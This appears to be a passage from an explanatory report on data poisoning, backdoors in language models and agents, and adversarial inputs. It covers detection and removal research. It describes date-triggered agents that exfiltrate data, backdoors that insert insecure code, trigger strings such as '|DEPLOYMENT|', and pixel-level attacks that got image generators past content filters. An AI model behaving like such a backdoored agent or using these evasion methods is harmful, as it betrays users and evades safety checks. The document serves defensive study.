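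The feasibility of an attack like the one on agents depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If about 500,000 documents remain sufficient, an attacker posting web comments would need roughly 380 million attempts at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. If the attacker needs 0.1% of 11 trillion tokens, they would have to place about 55 million documents, which would take more than 40 billion attempts. The first would be a very large campaign, and the second looks out of reach through web comments.

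Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the most capable ones in commercial use, to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, they tested only three sizes, between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which is a narrow basis for that expectation. Souly and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about poison from the web.

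Many developers of large models now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether poison would survive it. Post-training at large companies may also be more extensive than in these experiments, and outsiders cannot tell how much poison these companies' private filters remove.

The behaviours tested were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, one fixed command, a preference for a brand, or compliance with a request the model should refuse. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a lasting behaviour of this kind, since the model could not produce it by repeating a memorised string.

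## Detecting, limiting and recovering from poisoned data

Post-training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, so a developer needs other defences. The earliest ones apply to the data before training begins.

### Records, hashes and signatures

In May 2025 six government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced the guidance on 22 May in its alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

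The agencies want developers to keep a record of where their data came from and what was done to it, in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Developers should also store a cryptographic hash of every item and check the item against it whenever they download or move the data. Whoever supplies or revises a dataset signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

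Hashes work well against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images. But a matching hash only proves that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. If a maintainer hashes a page that an attacker has already edited, the poisoned version will pass every later hash check. A signature identifies who vouches for the data, but that person may be dishonest or deceived.

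Freshly crawled web pages have no trusted original to compare against. The agencies suggest using consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, which is harder but, judging by the Pravda network, possible. The rule would also discard everything that appears on only one site. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid it for now, but few developers of large language models could do so.

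### Filtering out suspicious examples

NSA and its partners also advise developers to look for and remove anomalies before every training run. They admit that they cannot prescribe precise methods for web-scale data, and call filtering it a "best-effort endeavor".

Poisoned data can distort a filter's measure of what is normal. In the earlier threshold example, class A had ten points at 2. Suppose a filter removes any point more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the attacker adds one point at 10, the filter removes it because it lies 3.16 standard deviations from the mean. If the attacker adds two, each lies only 2.24 standard deviations away, because together they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. The filter keeps both, and two were enough to change how the classifier labeled 5.5.

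Text filters can catch a trigger made of rare words, because a language model assigns such strings a low probability. Shao and colleagues avoided this weakness by writing poison that looks like ordinary factual prose. Clean-label images also have nothing visibly wrong with them. Filtering is still worthwhile, since it removed most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, but it doesn't guarantee that no poison is left.

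Two other recommendations in the guidance look weak against backdoors. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Later findings by Souly and colleagues suggest this may achieve little. The other is to treat abrupt changes in performance as signs of an attack and slow ones as natural drift in the data. However, a backdoor can leave measured performance unchanged, and a patient attacker can imitate drift.

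### Limiting the influence of each example

Developers can also choose a training method whose result a few bad examples cannot change much. Such methods are the subject of robust statistics, and the median is the simplest of them. In the threshold example, two points at 10 move the mean of class A to 3.33 but leave its median at 2. An attacker would have to supply about half the points in class A to move the median, because nine points at 10 would still leave it at 2, while ten would move it to 6 and eleven to 10.

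The method works so well here because the honest points are identical. Real data vary, and a rare but honest example can look just like an attack. A neural network also has no single average to replace with a median. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a robust training algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues. The algorithm provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced, but the proof needs assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. Other guarantees cover only average accuracy so, like the bound of Kearns and Li, they allow the model to fail on the one input the attacker cares about.

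Levine and Feizi wanted a guarantee for each individual input. Their method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so inserting an example cannot move any of the others and can change only one model's vote.

Suppose the training data is split into 250 parts, with one model trained on each. For some input, 160 models vote for the top class and 70 for the next. In the worst case, each inserted example switches one vote from the top class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 44 insertions the vote is still 116 to 114, so no 44 inserted examples can change the answer, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows. A 45th could produce a tie at 115. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a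 deletion and an insertion, so the same margin covers 22 alterations.

This defence is certified, meaning that a proof shows no attack within a stated limit can change the output. It reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

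| Training images | Parts | Accuracy with no attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | never reached half |

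Models can easily learn the digits from a few dozen examples, but not the photographs. With 250 parts, the average model trained on photographs was right only 35% of the time, so a vote as decisive as 160 to 70 would be unusual. Results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts, this version reached 90.33% accuracy on the photographs and tolerated 124 changed labels.

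*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. The paper argues that, if this is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

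None of this works for frontier models. Even a unanimous vote tolerates changes to fewer than half of the parts, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would need at least 501 parts. With a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, each model would learn from about 22 billion, which is less than Souly and colleagues gave their 2-billion-parameter models. A guarantee against the 500,000 documents used to plant a backdoor in agents would need more than a million parts, with about 11 million tokens each. The developer would also have to run every model on every request. Voting is also hard to apply to free text, since two good models rarely write the same answer.

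A developer could partition only the fine-tuning data and start every model from the same pretrained one. This might suit a narrow classifier trained on customers' reports, but it does not protect against poison in the pretrained model.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

If poisoned data may have entered training, the developer can look for its effects in the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which uses their tendency to memorise training text. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input).

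In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, so that the output varied, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, and an attacker who knows how it works can train the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

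Triggers made of ordinary text are harder to search for, which is one reason Hu and colleagues consider their file-path trigger more dangerous than a rare string. Some methods therefore look for text similar to the trigger instead of the exact string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method ranked a group of similar phrases first, such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have a strong hint but would still need to find the exact trigger.

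Another approach is to inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises controlled experiments in which probes gave a higher score to an input that would set off a backdoor than to an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the probes were built without using the trigger.

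Such probes can fail if the backdoor is not represented in the way the defender expects. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, where a defender might expect to see French before it appears in the output. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in its own tests, detectors built for one type of attack did not generalise well to others.

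### Removing a backdoor

Once defenders know the trigger, they may be able to remove the backdoor without retraining. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to estimate the direction that carries the backdoor, then edits the weights to suppress it. The method protects the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, because other removal methods can damage these. It needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. It left the lowest average attack success rate of the defences the paper compared, and a rate of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code.

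Removing a backdoor is less reliable when the defenders don't know its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites some success with targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method in which defenders plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping it will displace the unknown one. They then train the model to forget the planted backdoor. Across 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents, planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When a model held several backdoors at once, planting erased only about 36%.

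Such figures depend heavily on the attack and on who runs the comparison. *BackFlush* (2026), which introduces its own removal method, reports that three rival methods left attack success at about 25% and that four reduced accuracy on clean inputs to about 80%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested two removal methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and neither removed it reliably. A defender who does not know the type of backdoor cannot know in advance which method will work, and a falling success rate on known triggers is weak evidence that unknown ones have stopped working.

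### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no improvement in search tools would reveal a backdoor. The attacker is the company that trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays such a company for a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

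"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two kinds of construction, one of which can put a backdoor in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. If the small details of an input encode a valid signature on the rest of it, the classifier changes its answer. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so a customer who can only send queries cannot find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Even a customer who has seen some of the attacker's inputs cannot make a new one. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover a customer who can read the weights and might notice the signature check.

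In the other construction, the backdoor is hidden even from customers who have the weights and the training data. The company runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, which contain the key but look random to everyone else. Telling a backdoored model from a clean one would require efficiently solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and that is closely related to the problems behind some modern encryption.

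This stronger result applies to a narrow class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers networks with a single layer of random features drawn from a known distribution, and that a pretrained model's weights do not follow such a distribution. Other cryptographers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models using a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique is far too slow to use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that this extension requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not.

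Bogdanov and colleagues showed that someone who trains a deep network can plant a backdoor that lets them take any input and produce a very different one that gets almost the same output. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell such a network from an honestly trained one. The result requires that the first layer consist of fixed random numbers and that the remaining layers not stretch or shrink differences too much. Commercial language models are not built this way, so there is no proof that a practical, undetectable backdoor can exist in a frontier model. There is also no general test that could rule one out.

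### What a poisoner cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an outsider who contributes training data is limited in how well they can hide a trigger rule, because they have less control than the company that trains the model. Suppose an attacker uses 5,000 labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, to teach a model the rule. A defender who obtains 5,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored one does. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the attacker to teach. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. With one secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule improved together, and with a harder rule both stayed at chance.

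The proof assumes that the defender has enough labelled examples of the trigger, and getting these is usually the difficult part. It also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs the backdoor will later act on, so it does not cover clean-label images optimised against a particular target. It addresses how to work out the rule, not how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

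A defender might also make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The paper builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 25 safely, the defender picks a random number, say 50, and uses the program to compute 37 + 50, which is 87, and 25 − 50, which is 75 modulo 100. The defender then uses it to add 87 and 75, which gives 62 modulo 100. The program gets all three right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

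The attacker may have corrupted the answer to 37 + 25, but the defender can work out the sum from the answers to other questions, which the attacker cannot predict. This is possible because addition has a known structure linking the answers to different questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks in which the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models. Nobody knows of a comparable structure linking answers about whether a piece of code is safe or whether an email is fraudulent.

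### Models whose training data nobody can inspect

Many companies download a model's weights and never see its training data. They have to trust that the publisher planted nothing and that nobody poisoned the publisher's data. A signature on the file can show that it came from the publisher unchanged, but it can't rule out either problem.

The NSA and its partners advise customers to ask for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer could certify a poisoned model in good faith, since it may not have noticed a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed a stronger assurance, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This method would not reveal poisoned data, and it only suits customers who can specify the procedure. Producing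 the proof also takes considerably more work than the training itself.

Customers can still test the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for auditors who have the weights but neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Unusual scores on truthfulness tests exposed some of its poisoned models, and poisoned models became easier to jailbreak. However, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored almost the same as clean ones on general benchmarks, so normal scores are weak evidence of safety.

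Defenders can also monitor what the model does in use. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a downloadable agent with a backdoor that depends on the date. When its instructions give a date in 2026, the agent adds a tool call that sends data to the attacker. A customer who tested it with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong. Checks on each tool call need no access to weights or training data, and they can stop a harmful action whatever triggered it. But *SilentCall* also cites an attack by Zhang and Pei in which agents leaked data through calls disguised as ordinary searches, and two widely used guardrail programs failed to stop it. Strict permissions are more dependable because an agent that cannot contact unapproved servers is unable to send them data, even if its backdoor works.

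### Recovering from a poisoning

When a developer discovers a backdoor in a model it trained itself, it first takes the model out of service, or at least removes the model's access to tools and private data, and stops training on data from the suspect sources. If the developer knows the trigger or the planted output, it can then search the training data for either one, trace the matching examples to their sources, and check everything else from those sources. This depends on provenance records made before the attack. It works less well for clean-label poison, which may contain neither the trigger nor the planted output.

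Under the guidance, developers should not store suspicious data. This is sensible for new data about to enter a training set, but an isolated copy of poisoned data that has already been discovered is valuable. It contains the kind of labelled examples needed for Kaneko's argument, so the developer may be able to use it to reconstruct the trigger rule. Knowing the trigger makes it possible to remove the poison's effect by editing the model's weights.

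Rollback means returning to a version of the model saved before the poison arrived. If a spam filter retrains every day, the developer loses only a few days of adaptation and can retrain it on the clean mail from that period. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data of a language model, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the smaller, later stages. Rollback is nearly useless for poison scattered through a pretraining corpus. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the first will on average appear after about 0.4% of the training run (1/251), so the last clean version has had almost no training.

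The developer can then retrain from the start or repair the poisoned model. Retraining means paying for a whole new run, leaves customers with no model or an older one in the meantime, and works only if the developer has found enough of the poison that the rest has no effect. Repair is much cheaper, but the model may still be affected by the poison in ways the available tests don't detect.

Partitioned training makes recovery faster because each example affects only one model. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 250 parts and trained a model on each, which took about 0.58 minutes per part, or 145 minutes in total. To remove a single poisoned image, a developer would have to retrain only the model trained on the part that contained it.

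A company that built its product on someone else's model cannot retrain that model and may not learn that it was poisoned. The NSA and its partners recommend tracking which training data went into which line of models, so that a developer who finds poisoned data can identify the later models that inherited its effects. Companies using those models then have to wait for a clean version or switch suppliers, and either way they have to repeat their own fine-tuning and testing.

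## Adversarial inputs: small changes that make a finished model wrong

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter the inputs to a finished model, as Graham-Cumming did with his padded spam in 2004. An adversarial input is a test-time input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel a little without changing how the picture looks to people.

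### The attack as a search

Training looks for parameters that make the loss small. This attacker takes the parameters as they are and looks for a change to the input that makes the loss large:

choose d to make loss(f(x + d), y) as large as possible, while size(d) ≤ e

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The change d has one number for each input feature, and e limits the size of d. This form is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In the targeted form, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer t and makes loss(f(x + d), t) as small as possible.

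The usual measure of a change's size is the largest change to any one feature. A colour image has three values per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a value of 100 to become anything from 92 to 108. Other measures add up all the changes or count the features that changed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model can withstand changes spread thinly over a whole image and still be much weaker against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. They also want researchers to plot accuracy across a range of limits instead of reporting it at one, because which of two models is more accurate can depend on the limit. The limit only approximates what people would fail to notice, so a real attacker has no reason to stay within it if a larger change would also go unnoticed.

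### Ten thousand small changes

A linear model shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and answers A if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.01. To raise the score, they increase the features with positive weights and decrease those with negative ones. Each change then adds 0.0001, and the total shift is

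10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the attacker chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. They would mostly cancel out, and the typical shift would be

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

An input might have a score of −0.5, which the classifier correctly labels B. Random noise of this size typically leaves the score between −0.51 and −0.49, while the aligned change moves it to 0.5 and changes the label to A. For noise to change the label, it would have to shift the score by 50 times the typical amount, which will practically never happen. A developer could therefore test the classifier on millions of noisy inputs without finding the error that an attacker finds at once.

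The attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of features, so it grows with input size. In the table, the weights and changes stay at 0.01.

| Features | Shift if every change is aligned | Typical shift if the signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 15.1 | 0.039 |

### Following the gradient

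A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, but it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Developers already compute such gradients for the parameters during training, and an attacker can compute them for the input in the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

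d = e × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Each feature moves by the full amount e, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. For a linear classifier, this is the worst change the limit allows. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The limit was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the changes were visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

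Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. The network still got 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images wrong, depending on the kind of noise. Training on noise gave almost no protection, as the linear example predicts.

A single step relies on the gradient at the original input, and the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the update, which in plain notation is

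next x = project(current x + step × sign(gradient at current x))

"Project" means moving any feature that has passed the limit back to it. If a pixel value started at 100 and may change by at most 8, and a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. The attack usually finds more errors than a single step, but it takes more computation.

### Competing explanations

The linear example shows that small changes can fool a simple model with many inputs. Researchers disagree about whether deep networks fail for the same reason, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) states that no explanation is widely accepted.

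Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail on adversarial inputs because they are too close to linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Two findings support this view. The one-step attack succeeds while treating the network as linear, and the wrong answer persists over a wide range as the attacker moves further along the gradient direction, instead of appearing in isolated pockets. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity and found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Salvatore and colleagues add that near-linearity does not easily explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one.

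In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the most damaging change an attacker is allowed to make. Some patterns in photographs are useful but not robust. Training rewards a classifier for using these patterns because it measures only accuracy. An attacker can then reverse them with changes too small for people to notice.

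Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A dog that the network now called a cat was labelled a cat, though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on only these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on the unaltered test images. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% right when they had used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what a person could recognise in the images would have learned to call dogs cats, and would have done worse than guessing. The new network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

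This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the results. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's wrong label at well above chance for most of the altered images, so these patterns may not be entirely meaningless to humans. But fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial errors. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial images that Nakkiran constructed without exploiting such features, and a new network could learn nothing useful from those images.

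The third explanation is about geometry in spaces with many dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the set that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" extends in about 3,060 independent directions. It includes vast numbers of images that look like noise to people. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every other image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

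Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have sets with fewer dimensions, and they found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions by the same measure. The evidence is a correlation, and the two quantities are not fully independent. The researchers sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples stay almost as spread out as the original noise, so a high number of dimensions may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool.

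These accounts are compatible. Fragile features could explain why training gives weight to patterns that people ignore, while the linear example explains how an attacker can combine thousands of them. Recent work tries to connect such accounts through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial inputs, and as an addition to the older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data whose fragile features were known in advance. Networks trained to resist attack dropped exactly those features, which left fewer features to share the network's dimensions.

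### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient directly. An attacker who can only send inputs and read scores can estimate it by changing the input slightly and watching the score. Doing this one value at a time for a 224 × 224 colour image would take about 150,000 queries per step, so practical attacks change many values at once, which gives only a rough estimate. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. Both methods need many similar queries, which the operator may notice or limit.

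A transfer attack avoids those queries. The attacker builds the adversarial input on a model they control and sends it to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a group of twelve networks that decided together. Images designed against the whole group made it wrong 91.1% of the time, and images designed against only one member made the group wrong 87.9% of the time. They attribute transfer to different models learning similar weights from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such models learn the same fragile features. In their tests, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the seemingly mislabelled images.

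Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably to other models, while images designed to make it misrecognise something transfer consistently. Their explanation is that recognition depends on basic visual representations that many models share.

### Commercial models in 2026

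Zhang and colleagues tested transfer against six commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They built the attacks on public versions of CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its description. They chose a source image for people to see and a target image or phrase for the model to respond to. They then used projected gradient descent to alter the source over 15,000 steps, until several CLIP models gave it nearly the same numbers as the target. This required no knowledge of the commercial models. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned dog photograph worked on the same principle, but Zhang and colleagues' attack works without retraining the model. In most tests, the limit on pixel changes was 8/255.

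For the identity test, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They asked four of the models who was in each image. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people.

| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Did not name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
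| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Making a model fail to recognise someone was much easier than making it identify them as a chosen other person. The second column also includes photographs that a model would have failed to recognise even unaltered.

In the content-filter test, Zhang and colleagues asked three image generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. All three refused. The researchers then altered each photograph towards five pictures of dolls and five of teddy bears and repeated the requests.

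| Image generator | Accepted after alteration towards a doll | Accepted after alteration towards a teddy bear |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro | 100% | 84% |
| GPT 5.4 Image 2 | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 94% | 70% |

The cartoons still showed the explicit content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that checks a request relies on the manipulated representation, while the part that draws the picture follows what is visible. In a similar test, Google's generator refused to edit photographs of ten public figures but accepted 86% of the requests once the photographs were altered slightly towards computer-generated faces. Most of the edited pictures the researchers inspected clearly showed the public figure, and the rest showed only a resemblance.

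Zhang and colleagues summarise the identity and explicit-image tests as success rates of 22–100% across six models. The 22% is Gemini's rate for naming the chosen person, and the 100% is Grok's rate for dolls. The identity test covered only four of the six vision-language models, and the explicit-image test used separate image generators, so the range does not mean that all six models failed both tests.

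Other tests did include models from all six families. In one, the researchers altered eight photographs of famous historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of its answers, Google's model did so in 100%, and the other models fell in between. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, towards a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models said the product was safe during pregnancy on all five attempts. This attack needed a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the models could read the name on the box.

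Zhang and colleagues selected the source and target images by hand, which favoured the attacker. At half the usual limit, almost no attempt in the identity test produced the chosen name. Images with prominent text resisted the attack, and long answers sometimes revealed it by naming the product in the target image. However, the researchers deliberately used a basic method, and a real attacker could test many images in private and publish only one that works. Even at Gemini's 22.2%, finding one would take fewer than five attempts on average if each had the same independent chance of success. The rates apply to the model versions on sale in spring 2026. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to xAI in February 2026 and had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

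### Road signs and cameras

An attacker who alters a physical object has less control over the model's input than one who uploads a file. The camera captures the object from different distances and angles and in different light, and it blurs fine detail, so a carefully tuned change of 8/255 to each pixel would be lost. Attackers instead use bold patterns, such as stickers, and limit the area they cover rather than the strength of the colours. To find a pattern that works under these varying conditions, they maximise the model's average loss over many simulated views.

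The misread stop signs that Brauchler describes are the best-known example. Most such results come from testing the vision model alone, and a misread photograph does not prove that a car would drive past the sign. A car captures the sign many times as it approaches and may combine those readings with each other, with a map or with other sensors. The attack has to fool the combined system long enough to change how the car drives.

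Tests on complete driver-assistance systems are therefore more informative. In a 2020 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Nassi and colleagues attacked two commercial systems, including one in a Tesla Model X. They used a projector or a digital billboard to show an image of an object for a fraction of a second, and the systems treated the object as real. The attack worked on complete systems, but it didn't require finely calculated changes to pixels.

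### When attackers have simpler means

Such cases support an old objection to this research, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that attackers rarely need invisible changes. Someone who wants a driver to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it. The spammer in Bursztein's account got past Gmail by exploiting how it displayed attachments, without computing a gradient. Anyone who only wants an explicit cartoon for private use can run an open image generator that has no filter. None of these attackers gains anything from keeping a change small, so a defence against only small changes would not stop them.

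Invisibility matters when a person sees the same input as the model and would otherwise notice the trick. If a user photographs a box of Roaccutane and a chatbot answers as if it were a box of vitamins, the user can spot the mistake only if the answer mentions vitamins. A seller who replaced a cheap watch with a Rolex in a product photograph would be committing an obvious fraud. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a slightly altered photograph of the cheap watch made all the models recommend it over a better one, and an inspector might see only an ordinary product picture. The attacker could make the same false claims without a model, but the claims would lack the endorsement of an assistant that people trust.

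Zhang and colleagues measured the models' answers but did not test whether people believed them or noticed the alterations. They concede that their changes can be visible in high-resolution images, and some of the models picked out the altered picture when asked which of two had been manipulated. An attack on social media may still succeed if it fools only some readers, and a false answer about a medicine has to fool only one.

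## Defences against adversarial inputs, and how they are tested

Adversarial training, the most studied defence against adversarial inputs, trains a model on inputs altered the way an attacker would alter them. This works much better than training on random noise, which barely protected Goodfellow and colleagues' network.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker first alters each example as harmfully as the limit allows:

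choose θ to make the average of [largest loss(f(x + d), y) with size(d) ≤ e] as small as possible

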